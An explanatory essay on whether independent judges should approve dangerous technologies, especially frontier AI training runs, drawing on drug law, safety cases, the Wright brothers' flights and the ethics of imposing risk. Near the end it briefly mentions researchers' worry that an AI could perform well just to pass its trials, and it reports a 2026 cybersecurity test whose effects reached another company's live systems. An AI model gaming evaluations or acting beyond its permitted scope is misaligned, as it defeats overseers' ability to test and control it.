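# Green-light safety review: should independent judges approve a dangerous technology before it is built?

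## What a green-light review is

In a green-light review, people independent of the builder examine a project, and it may not go ahead until they approve it. The review is one way of handling third-party risk, the risk that a technology will injure or kill people who had no part in building it and never agreed to the danger. Nuclear reactors, new drugs and engineered viruses all carry this risk. Makers of drugs and aircraft in the United States already work under rules of this kind. People disagree about whether the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence should too, and about the more basic question of when anyone should need an outsider's permission to try something dangerous.

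That basic question came up in an exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum whose users often discuss the dangers of AI. On 23 October 2024 a pseudonymous user, Lorec, published *A metaphor: what “green lights” for AGI would look like*. The post used a first aeroplane flight as a metaphor to set out conditions that builders should meet before switching on an AGI (artificial general intelligence), a machine that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can do. A reader asked how many of those green lights the Wright brothers could have shown. Lorec did not know the history but guessed "probably zero", then asked why someone else should have had to judge the Wrights' project for safety when they had risked only their own lives.

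The post drew six votes and a score of −1, so it is not an authoritative source. The reply is still useful because it bases the need for an outside judge on who could get hurt. Lorec argues that the Wrights could skip the review because they endangered nobody else, not because they were skilled. Lorec does not exempt AGI, fearing that a badly built one would take control of the future away from everybody.

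### Audits, liability and other safeguards

American drug law shows how easily people lump different safeguards together. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts how that law came about. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous, and it contained diethylene glycol, a lethal antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, but the drug killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that let the FDA recall and seize products, inspect factories, and demand evidence that a new drug was safe before it went on sale.

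Only one of those powers, the demand for evidence before sale, is a green-light review. A recall begins after the product has been sold, and an inspection need not stop anything. *Certified Safe* uses the term approval regulation for a regime in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that show it is safe. This is a green-light review backed by law. In a weaker version, for instance, a funder could release its money only once a panel of outsiders had agreed to the project.

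An audit is an outside examination of what a developer claims or does, and it does not by itself decide whether the project may proceed. Even if an auditor finds appalling practices, the company can carry on unless some other rule attaches a consequence to the finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies auditing to the safety and security practices of leading AI companies, with levels of assurance graded by how much confidence an audit can support. The paper also has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor. A green-light review faces the same risks, and they may be greater there because the company has more to gain from the verdict.

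Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, lets the builder decide whether to go ahead. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing AI to the idea that some harms would be so severe that a rule applying only afterwards comes too late. This slightly understates the effect of liability, because a builder who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. *Certified Safe* treats the prospect of a negligence claim as an extra cost of taking risks. But the incentive stops working where the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

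Incident reporting requires a builder to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. An emergency stop power lets an authority halt a project already under way. Both allow the builder to start without approval, and the project continues if the authority is slow, short of staff or unaware of the problem. Under a green-light review, the builder must wait for approval even if the authority fails to act.

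### Four choices in every regime

Whoever sets up a green-light review has to decide at what stage it happens, who judges, which side carries the burden of proof, and whether the verdict is binding.

Judges can review a technology before research, before building or before release. If they wait until release, they can examine the finished technology, but its builders have already run any risks of making and testing it. Reviewing before research avoids those risks but leaves judges little to examine besides a plan.

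Smith considers three possible judges: the US Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy with its national laboratories, and a new agency or commission. He finds no clean fit among the existing departments, and expertise in machine learning is mostly in industry and universities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or by boards. A company's own board is probably not independent. In an essay on how the Wright brothers managed risk, the blog The Roots of Progress leaves the judgement of how careful to be to experts in the field, "the technologists on the frontier of progress", though it does not claim that the brothers' exact approach would transfer to AI. If the people who understand a technology best are mostly the people building it, any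 review regime has to give up some expertise to make its judges more independent.

The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is thin. Under approval regulation, the maker must show that the product is safe, while the alternative lets the project proceed unless an authority shows that it is dangerous. A law can also split the burden. The 1938 drug law required makers to submit evidence but gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, which put much of the burden back on the agency. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, and after that the FDA could also require clinical trials of whether a drug worked.

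A verdict is binding if the builder cannot lawfully go ahead against it. Otherwise it is advice. A company can also stop itself, as the AI developer OpenAI did in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until it had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models do what their developers intend. This was not a green-light review, because OpenAI imposed the pause itself and could lift it.

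### Two ways of being wrong

Judges can err by letting an unsafe project go ahead (a false approval) or by stopping or delaying one that would have been safe (a false refusal).

| | The project would have been safe | The project would have done serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges approve** | Right approval | False approval |
| **Judges refuse or delay** | False refusal | Right refusal |

Thalidomide belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected the application to sell it in the United States, and doctors later found that it caused birth defects. Her refusal did not protect everyone in the United States, where *Certified Safe* counts 17 cases. We know that Kelsey was right because other countries allowed the drug to be sold. Judges who refuse a project that nobody else then builds may never learn which cell of the bottom row their decision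 belongs in.

How cautious judges should be depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose they put the chance that a project is unsafe at *p*, the harm from a false approval at *H*, and the loss from a false refusal at *L*. Approval then has an expected loss of *pH* and refusal one of (1 − *p*)*L*, so refusal is better whenever *p* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *H*). If the harm would be 99 times the loss, any chance of danger above one per cent is enough to refuse. In practice, *p* is hard to estimate for a first attempt because there is no record to draw on. Third-party risk also gives builders a reason to understate *H*, since they collect the reward while strangers bear most of the harm. The Wrights had no such reason if they endangered only themselves. *Certified Safe* describes the AI industry's position as the reverse of theirs, with concentrated rewards and widely distributed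 risks.

*L* deserves the same care. Smith warns that loopholes or an incompetent agency could leave serious dangers uncovered, and that overbroad restrictions could halt progress for no good reason or keep a few powerful companies dominant. *Certified Safe* favours approval regulation but says that its own test for which AI models need approval, the amount of computation used in training, might not exclude safe ones.

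### The safety case

In several dangerous industries, judges review a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service.

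The developer writes the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts: objectives, which define what counts as safe enough; evidence; arguments, which connect the evidence to the objectives; and scope, which specifies the system and setting the case covers. Test results alone are not a safety case, because somebody still has to argue that they show the risk is acceptable. A list of precautions is not enough either, because a developer can follow every item on it and still produce something dangerous.

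For AI, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence by kind. Developers can test how a system behaves, for example by having people attack it to find its faults ("red-teaming"). They can also compare it with other systems or with human performance, ask experts for structured judgements where the tests are incomplete, study the internal mechanisms that produce its behaviour, and collect records of its real-world use. Most of this evidence can be gathered only once the system exists, so a safety case written before then has to rely on expert judgement, theory, and results from earlier or smaller systems.

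### How an AI model comes into being

Building an AI model is less familiar than building a bridge or an aircraft, where outsiders can review the drawings before construction starts. Smith divides a model's life into three stages. The developer first buys or rents a computing cluster, typically thousands of specialised chips. The cluster then carries out the training run, the computation that produces the model. The model starts as a structure of random numbers with no abilities, and the computers adjust those numbers as they process enormous quantities of data, until the model can write software or pass the bar exam. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computers strengthen the behaviour that earned a good score. In the final stage, deployment, the developer puts the trained model to use, either internally, for its own staff and projects,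 or externally, for customers.

So building a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) means training it, and a review "before it is built" happens before the training run begins, when there is no model to test. Testing comes later and is repeated. METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, a template for company policies, commits the developer to checking for hazardous abilities during development, before deployment and after it.

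Review before release would be simpler, but it is not enough because a model can do harm before customers have it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a cybersecurity test at OpenAI spilled over into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The following month OpenAI was requiring its strictest security safeguards for training and testing work on its Astra models, and many of those jobs were on hold until they complied. Smith had pointed to another danger, that a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster during training. Internal deployment is also a problem. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally but only some internal uses, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use inside a company among the main ways a developer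 could evade an approval rule.

Regulators could require licences at different stages. Smith imagines Microsoft needing a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI needing one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. A single licence might instead cover every stage, or the law might require a licence only for deployment but make it depend on how safely the developer trained the model. That last design gives developers a reason to be careful during training, but nobody outside the company would have approved the training run.

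*Certified Safe* describes a version with two approvals, modelled on how American regulators certify aircraft types. A developer must obtain a training authorisation before starting a run above some large amount of computation. The developer submits details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures. During training, which is monitored, the developer and regulator draw up the requirements for lawful deployment and an experiment to test each one. The developer runs the experiments once the model is trained. If the model meets the requirements, the developer may deploy it under stated conditions.

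Judges at the first of those gates have to work from forecasts. In the LessWrong exchange, Lorec argued that this makes AGI harder than flight, because a pilot can practise in a simulator, but simulating an intelligent computation means running it. Developers have partial substitutes. While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained and tested models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved. It is uncertain how far such results carry over to a bigger and more capable model, and the judges would have to decide how much to trust them.

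People take three positions on whether dangerous technologies should need prior approval. Some think that a project which endangers third parties should need the consent of independent judges before it goes ahead. Others think that builders should need nobody's permission but should be held responsible for any harm they cause. A third group, which more or less includes Lorec, thinks that nobody should build AGI for now because no one is yet able to give it a meaningful green light. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about three factual questions: whether judges can tell a safe first attempt from an unsafe one, whether reviewers stay independent and their verdicts stand, and how much is lost by refusing or delaying a project that would have been safe.

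## The Wright brothers as a test case

Orville and Wilbur Wright, who owned a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. Lorec thought they needed no outside judge because they "were only risking their own lives". That was nearly true while they were inventing the aeroplane, when a few other people, some of them children, shared the danger, but it was no longer true once they were selling the machine.

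### Kites, gliders and a borrowed pasture

The Wright brothers first endangered people in 1899, when a kite Wilbur was flying dived toward some small boys. He was testing wing-warping, a way of balancing an aircraft by twisting its wings so that one side lifts more than the other. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* quotes Orville's recollection that the cords went slack in the dive and the kite came down so fast that the boys fell on their faces to avoid it.

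The next year the brothers took a full-size glider to Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, where the wind was strong and the dunes would soften a landing. They began cautiously, flying it on a tether, empty or loaded with up to 50 pounds of chain, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Brothers' 1900 Kite and Glider Experiments*. On 17 October they put Tom Tate on it, a ten-year-old whose uncle had given Wilbur lodging. Wilbur made free glides the next day. Tom's tethered flight was probably gentler than Wilbur's glides, but a ten-year-old cannot agree to a risk in the way an adult can.

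The Wright brothers had hoped to learn to balance a glider on a tether, where a fall would do little damage, but their glider produced too little lift. In 1901 they built one with nearly twice the wing area, which they describe in *The Early History of the Airplane* as much larger than their predecessors had thought safe. It too produced far less lift than they had calculated, so they turned to gliding freely downhill. They knew the danger, because the death of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal in 1896 had revived their interest in flight.

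The poor lift also made the Wrights distrust the published tables of air pressure. They built two testing machines and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at every 2.5 degrees from zero to 45, without endangering anybody. When one result looked absurd, they checked it with a weather vane made from two flat plates, which swung as their figures predicted. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 flights in a new glider, some against a wind of 36 miles an hour.

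The brothers put the engine of their 1903 powered machine to one side of the pilot, so that it could not fall on him in a headlong crash. They had invited everyone living within five or six miles to watch, and on 17 December five people came, including a boy from Nag's Head. The only injury the brothers record from that day came after the flying was over. A gust caught the parked machine, and John Daniels, who had come from the nearby lifesaving station to help, tried to hold it down. It rolled over and over with him inside, and he was badly bruised.

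In 1904 the brothers moved to Huffman Prairie, a borrowed pasture near Dayton. It was less isolated than the beach, with busy roads along two sides and electric trams passing every hour. That year they found that the machine would sometimes roll over sideways in a turn whatever the pilot did. In 1905 it tipped up while circling a honey locust tree, hit the tree, carried off several branches and flew home. They did not fully fix the fault until the end of September 1905, so for most of two seasons they flew an aircraft with a known control problem near a public road. They mostly flew low, and Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003) gives the 1904 machine's weight as only about 710 pounds, so the danger to passers-by was small, but the people on the trams had not agreed to it. The brothers stopped on 5 October because the flights were attracting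 too many people. Their account does not make clear whether they were worried about the crowd's safety or about protecting their trade secrets.

### Fort Myer, September 1908

The brothers did not fly again until May 1908, when they needed to show customers that the machine could carry two. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Airplane Passenger* reports that each of them took up Charles Furnas on 14 May. Furnas then helped Orville prepare for trials before the US Army, which Orville flew at Fort Myer, Virginia, while Wilbur gave demonstrations in France. The Army had specified a two-seater, so Orville had to carry a passenger. He took up Lieutenant Frank Lahm on 9 September, Major George Squier on 12 September and Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge on 17 September.

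Selfridge, the passenger, was an artillery officer on aeronautical duty with the Signal Corps, the Army branch that was buying the machine. Dayton Daily News' *The Wright Brothers* lists him as a member of the Corps's Aeronautical Board, so he was one of the official judges. He also belonged to a rival group of aeroplane builders under Alexander Graham Bell, and Orville suspected him of spying for it. He had already piloted one of that group's aircraft, either four months before the crash, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Father of Crash Investigation*, or in December 1907, according to U.S. Air Force's *1908 -- First Fatality in a Powered Aircraft*. The Air Force account also says he knew far more about aeroplanes than anyone else in the Army.

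According to Lahm's accident report, to which Martin (1993) wrote an introduction, Selfridge was due to leave for Missouri on 19 September and was "very anxious to make a flight" first. Lahm suggested the flight to Orville, who agreed. The Army's board of inquiry found that Selfridge flew "by authority", to receive instruction. He was therefore not a third party, since he volunteered, had permission, and understood the danger about as well as anyone then could.

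But his consent may not have been fully informed. That day Orville had fitted new propellers, about four inches longer than the old pair, to increase the machine's speed before the official speed trial. Lahm mentions no earlier flight with them in his report and does not say whether Selfridge knew they were new. About four minutes after take-off, one of the new propellers struck a wire that braced the rear rudder. The blade broke, the wire tore out of its socket, the rudder folded over, and the machine crashed. Selfridge died that evening of a fractured skull. Orville survived with a broken thigh and broken ribs.

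The people on the ground had agreed to much less risk than those on board. Private Allen, a mounted sentinel posted at the cemetery gate, was about 30 yards from the point of impact and tried to get himself and his horse out of the way as the airplane fell. More than 2,000 people had come to watch. If the propeller had broken over another part of the field, the first person killed by Orville's airplane might have been someone who had never thought of flying.

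The inquiry was not very independent either. Lahm had suggested the flight, then sat on the three-man board that called the loss of control "unavoidable". His own report of February 1909 was more informative, as it traced the accident to excessive vibration that had brought the wire and the propeller together. According to Martin, the brothers then changed the structure so that this could not happen again.

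### Crowds, and the first deaths among them

In August 1909 the Wrights' rival Glenn Curtiss won the main speed prize at the first international air meeting, at Reims in France. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Ladies and Gentlemen, the Aeroplane*, the Wrights then concluded that they would have to compete to keep their reputation, and in January 1910 Wilbur was ready to discuss going into the exhibition business. Exhibition flying depended on crowds, which the brothers had tried not to attract in 1904 and 1905.

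Deaths in aeroplane accidents rose quickly. The New York Times' *Aeroplane Victims Now Number 100* (1911) counted one in 1908, four in 1909, 32 in 1910 and 63 in 1911 up to mid-October. Some of the dead were spectators. Aviation Safety Network records that on 9 June 1910, at a showground in Worcester, England, a Blériot monoplane swerved into the crowd while taxiing and killed 34-year-old Ellen Pitt. She may have been the first spectator killed this way, but the record is based on press reports and does not confirm it.

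A more famous accident followed on 21 May 1911, at the start of a race from Paris to Madrid. The Spectator (1911) reported that an enormous crowd had burst the barriers and spread over the airfield. A pilot named Train was trying to land with a failing engine. Press Association's *Shocking Aeroplane Accident* reported that he steered to avoid the cavalry sent to clear the ground and hit a group of ministers. He killed Maurice Berteaux, the French minister for war, and severely injured Ernest Monis, the prime minister. That same week, Evening Star's *French Aerial Disaster* (1911) reported that an aeroplane had fallen among spectators at Kursk, in Russia, and injured many.

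Spectators consented in a sense by choosing to come, but few could have judged how likely a machine was to land on them. The Wrights caused none of these accidents, but the accidents matter for Lorec's claim because they show when the risk to third parties arose. Very few strangers were in danger while the aeroplane was being invented, but within a few years, flights in front of crowds endangered thousands. A review held only before the first flight would have been too early to catch most of that risk.

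### How the official judges did

The US government had judges of flying machines in these years, but they decided what to pay for and could not forbid anyone to fly. Their record before 1907 is poor.

The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification gave $50,000 for a machine by Samuel Langley, a scientist who had studied aerodynamics for 17 years. As Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts, he had flown large powered models and overseen development of an engine of more than 50 horsepower. He seemed a reasonable choice, but he had not solved the problem of control. In December 1903 his full-size machine collapsed at launch and fell into the Potomac, and his pilot, Charles Manly, barely survived. The Wrights flew nine days later with a quarter of the power. They had already rejected Langley's approach, which they described as mounting costly machinery "on wings which no one knew how to manage".

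In January 1905 the brothers wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin, about selling their aeroplane to the government. The War Department took it for another crank letter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer*. A covering note in Nevin's name asked only for a chance to demonstrate the machine. But the Board's reply, which Dayton History Books reproduces, declined to pay for experimental development and said that a device must first reach "the stage of practical operation without expense to the United States". It added that the Wrights' machine did not appear to have reached that stage. By then both brothers had flown circles lasting five minutes. Correspondence reproduced by SMU (Southern Methodist University) shows that the Board refused them again on 16 October 1905, the same month that Wilbur flew 24 miles without landing. In January 1907, *Letter from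 Samson W. Fuller to John H. Lorimer* (Fuller, 1907) confirmed that the policy on flying machines would not change.

Wilbur took the decision calmly. "They are the judges," he wrote in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*. Chanute (1905), an eminent engineer who had advised the brothers for years, called the government's decision a "blunder" in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*. The Board's caution is understandable after the Langley affair, but it was wrong to decide from a letter when it could have sent an officer to Dayton.

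The Signal Corps did better by making bidders fly. Its Specification No. 486, which DocsTeach's *Wreck of the Wright Brothers Flyer* dates to 23 December 1907, required a machine that could carry two people, reach 40 miles an hour and stay up for an hour. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the Corps received 41 bids and awarded two contracts. One went to the Wrights, for $25,000. The other went to Augustus Herring, who had bid $20,000 without having developed a powered aeroplane. The officers who read the bids had accepted his, but he never delivered an aeroplane for the required flight test.

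The Army's trials tested performance, with safety as one item on the list. The specification asked for "some device to permit a safe descent" if the propelling machinery failed, which was close to what happened in the accident that killed Selfridge. But he died on an unofficial flight before the formal trials began. Orville had fitted new propellers to prepare for the Army's speed test, and nobody had to approve them before a passenger flew. After the crash, the Army postponed delivery to the following summer. RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1909* records that the Army bought the aeroplane on 2 August 1909 for $30,000, including a $5,000 bonus for exceeding the specification.

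### What would an approval board have decided in 1903?

This is conjecture, but if American law in 1903 had required an independent board to approve any attempt at powered flight, the board's decision on the Wright brothers would probably have depended on which questions the law required it to consider.

A board that asked whether the machine was likely to fly safely would probably have found Langley easier to trust. Langley had a scientific reputation, government money and models that had flown. The Wrights had tables that contradicted everyone else's and an engine they had built themselves, and their propeller shafts kept failing. Even Chanute, the best-qualified outsider, thought they had allowed too little for friction in the driving chains. He put the usual loss at about 20 per cent, which would have used up their whole margin of power. The Wrights hung bags of sand from a chain, measured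 the loss again, and got the same 5 per cent. A board would probably have approved Langley and told the Wrights to provide more evidence, and after Langley's crash it might have refused everybody.

A board that asked only who besides the pilot could get hurt would have had a much easier job. It could have approved both Langley's launches over water and the Wrights' flights a few feet above sand, in front of five people, without knowing whether either machine would fly. The same question would have been more useful at Fort Myer, where a board could have asked, without knowing much about aerodynamics, how close the crowd would stand and whether Orville had flown alone with the new propellers.

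### When pilots and aircraft came to need a licence

The first rules came in 1911. Britain's Aerial Navigation Act, of 2 June, let the government close areas to flying but did not require licences. Parliament hurried it through before crowds gathered for the coronation of George V. On 8 June Connecticut passed a law to register aircraft and license their operators. *Airborne Pioneers* calls this the world's first aviation law, but the British act came six days earlier. According to Early Aviators' *A. Holland Forbes*, the Connecticut law was meant to protect public safety. An estimated 50,000 people had turned out for the state's first public flight. Forbes, a wealthy balloonist who had organised the state's aero club, wrote the basic draft and became its first commissioner of aeronautics, so the regulator was himself an enthusiast. In November a French decree required permits for aircraft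 and certificates for pilots.

Private clubs also tested pilots. Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines* notes that the Aero Club of America gave its first five licences in 1911 to established aviators, including both Wrights, and made later applicants pass a flight test.

After the First World War, governments expected civil aircraft to cross borders, and the Paris Convention of 1919 required certificates for aircraft and crews on international flights. The United States never ratified it. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, more than 22 years after the first flight, and put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Much of the pressure for the law came from the aviation industry, whose leaders believed that flying could not become a large business until federal rules made it safer.

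### Two readings for AI

Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, treats the Wright brothers as a model of how builders can exercise caution themselves. They worked on control before they added power, flew low, and kept the pilot on the ground when they could. He contrasts them with Louis Slotin, a Los Alamos physicist whose use of a screwdriver to keep a plutonium core from going critical led to his own death and put others in hospital. The contrast weakens Crawford's case for leaving the judgement to experts in the field, because Slotin was one of those experts.

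Crawford also argues that the Wrights could not have solved the control problem without building and testing an aeroplane. A reader on LessWrong replied that this was technically true but misleading, because the brothers learned most of what they needed from kites, wind-tunnel measurements and parts tested separately, and so needed relatively few dangerous attempts. The brothers' own account partly supports this reply, since they wrote that their laboratory experiments "alone made an early solution of the flying problem possible". On the reader's view, AI developers should look for their own equivalent of the wind tunnel.

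The Wrights' records support the reply more for the shape of wings and propellers than for control. The brothers needed hundreds of manned glides to learn to balance, and they discovered the fault in turning only when they flew the powered machine. Flying the glider as a tethered kite had also misled them, because in free flight a difference in angle between the two wings turned it the opposite way from what they expected. Tests on a safe substitute can be misleading about the dangerous case, as tests on a small AI model may be about a large one.

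Others draw on later practice. O'Connor's *The Right Stuff for AI* recommends "envelope expansion", in which test crews start with the conditions they understand best and expand from there one step at a time. He warns that the safe limits of an AI system may keep changing if the system keeps learning. Kevin Frazier wants mandatory test flights for AI and points out that the Wrights did not force the public to test their planes. That is fair of Kitty Hawk, but perhaps less so of Huffman Prairie, where trams carried passengers nearby.

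The comparison breaks down when we consider what a failure does to everyone else. When Orville crashed, the damage covered a small patch of one field, and everyone outside it survived to learn from the crash. Thousands of people could see that something had gone wrong, and investigators found paint from the propeller on the wire it had struck. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins describes how aviation became safe largely by tracing accidents to their causes, and how about 185,000 people died before the industry learned to spot hazards in shared data. He proposes similar sharing for AI.

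That could work for AI failures that are small enough to survive and plain enough to notice, but some would be neither. A model can act on computers far from the laboratory, as happened in the OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face, and its developers may not immediately see what it has done. An aeroplane also cannot choose to fly well just to pass its trials, whereas some researchers worry that an advanced AI could do the equivalent. Others doubt that AI systems will behave like adversaries. If the worried researchers are right, judges would learn less about an AI from a good test record than the Signal Corps learned about the Wright machine from an hour in the air.

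## The case for requiring independent approval

People who want green-light reviews to be compulsory argue that the decision does not belong to the builder alone, because the people in danger have rights. They also argue that builders who decide for themselves will go ahead too often, even when they are honest, because of their incentives and the number of builders who could go ahead.

### The right to endanger other people

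Lorec defends the Wrights on the ground that they risked only their own lives. This defence relies on a principle from *On Liberty* (1859), in which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill treated a definite risk of damage to other people in the same way as actual damage, as a matter for morality or law.

Mill might not have wanted a licence, though. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer of poison, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for honest uses. He preferred that the seller label it and record who bought it and why. Such a record helps to catch poisoners and may deter them, but it does much less to stop a builder who sincerely believes that a dangerous project is safe.

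Robert Nozick was an American philosopher who wanted the state to do very little. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked when people may prohibit an act that might violate somebody's rights, and when they should permit it as long as the person responsible pays compensation. Permitting the act with compensation fails if the victim dies. It also leaves everyone afraid of becoming a victim, and nobody compensates the people who were frightened but never hurt. Someone who acts first and pays later also keeps the whole benefit of the exchange, when the victim might have demanded a higher price beforehand.

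Nozick found no probability below which a risk stops violating rights, but he did not think people could forbid whatever frightened them. If they stop an epileptic from driving to make themselves safer, they owe him compensation for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. They owe nothing to a man they forbid to play Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer whose process is cheap but dangerous. An AI company refused permission for a dangerous training run would look more like the manufacturer than the epileptic.

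Driving is also the obvious objection to the whole argument. Every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, yet hardly anybody thinks that driving violates their rights. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson answers this objection in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a presumption that nobody may expose others to risk, then allows exceptions because social life would otherwise be impossible. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic can meet this condition because most people both create the danger and benefit from it, and someone who never drives still gets deliveries and ambulances.

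Driving is also a poor example of risk without permission, because most countries make drivers pass a test given by an independent examiner. The examiner does not approve each journey, but a single journey can kill only a limited number of people, and insurers can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of earlier journeys.

An AI developer could not meet Hansson's condition just by showing that everybody would gain from better medicines and cheaper goods, because the arrangement would still not be equitable. Most of the people exposed cannot impose a similar risk on the developer, and they have no say in how much risk it takes. If the developer alone judges whether they benefit, the condition gives them no protection. Asking everybody for consent would not work either, since one refusal could stop any project. Independent judges are a substitute for that consent. The moral argument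 does not settle who they should be, and an elected assembly might have a better claim to represent the public than a panel of engineers.

### What the builder gains and loses

The threshold for refusal is *L*/(*L* + *H*), where *L* is everyone's loss from a false refusal and *H* is everyone's harm from a false approval. A self-interested builder who receives only a fraction *g* of the gain and bears only a fraction *b* of the harm would go ahead whenever the chance of danger was below *gL*/(*gL* + *bH*).

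Suppose again that the harm would be 99 times the loss, so that a decision-maker who counted the effects on everyone would accept at most a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A company that kept half the gain and bore 5 per cent of the harm would accept up to about 9 per cent. If it bore only half of one per cent of the harm, it would accept up to about 50 per cent. These fractions are invented, but they illustrate how much a company's judgement can differ from the public's without anybody lying or misreading the evidence.

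A builder's caution depends on the ratio between their share of the harm and their share of the gain. A builder who bears most of the harm and receives little of the gain will be too cautious. At Kitty Hawk the Wrights would have borne nearly all the harm themselves, and they flew low over sand. The people who run an AI company would also die in a disaster that killed everybody, so they have some reason to prevent one. But a selfish executive would count only the loss of their own life, or their family's, rather than billions of lives. An executive who expects a rival to build the same thing next year may also think that stopping would make them little safer.

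*Certified Safe* gives this kind of competition as one reason to regulate AI. Companies expect an enormous reward for being the first to build a generally capable and economically useful system, so they have a strong reason not to delay a product for more tests. The paper cites a newspaper report from July 2024 that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to hurry through testing to meet a launch date. One episode is weak evidence about an industry, but it is what one would expect from these incentives.

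A compulsory review would change those incentives before the judges reached any verdict. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that firms do more testing under a regulator because it probably demands more evidence than they would demand of themselves. They also point out that drug companies make more money from their newest products than from older ones. Even an already profitable company therefore needs the regulator's good opinion for its next drug, which gives it a reason to behave well now. The same might hold for AI companies, whose models are soon out of date.

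### One optimist is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done the same and had not. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a wider problem. When several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person makes the decision for all.

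Auctions have the same structure. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the item's value.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, *N* people each estimate the value of a project. Its true value is *V*, and each estimate is *V* plus a random error. Each person wants to go ahead only if the project would do good, but must rely on their own estimate. If *V* is negative and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly estimating it as positive, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

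Suppose each builder has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful project safe and going ahead with it. With five independent builders, the chance that at least one proceeds is 23 per cent, and with ten it is 40 per cent, even though each builder is as careful as before. If the project is good, extra builders do no damage, since it matters little if a few are too timid when another will build it. Adding builders therefore reduces missed opportunities but makes disasters more likely.

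The calculation assumes that builders' errors are independent, but AI developers read much of the same research and hire from one another. If they all made the same mistake, the chance with ten builders would still be 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that one builder is enough to cause the harm and that the others cannot stop it. The problem arises even though everybody is assumed to be trying to serve the common good. Builders who expect to get rich have a further reason to overestimate the value of their own projects.

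The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But sharing may itself be dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon, and people who have seen the same facts often still disagree.

A second remedy needs no communication. Before acting, each person considers what being the only one in favour would suggest about their estimate, and requires a larger expected benefit to allow for it, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than they think the item is worth. In the paper's worked example, where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. By the paper's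 own account, few people could do this calculation for a real project.

The remaining remedy is to let the group decide. People might defer to existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or follow the result they think a vote would produce. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines.

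That remedy is the closest to a green-light review, but it differs in who votes. In the paper's main version, the voters are the people able to carry out the project, so the builders would be judging one another. The paper notes that this leaves out anyone who never acquired the means to do the project because they thought it was a bad idea. A computer scientist who believes that AGI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to be running a company that could build it. This seems to me a better reason for outside judges than the arithmetic, because a vote among the remaining builders would be biased however many of them took part.

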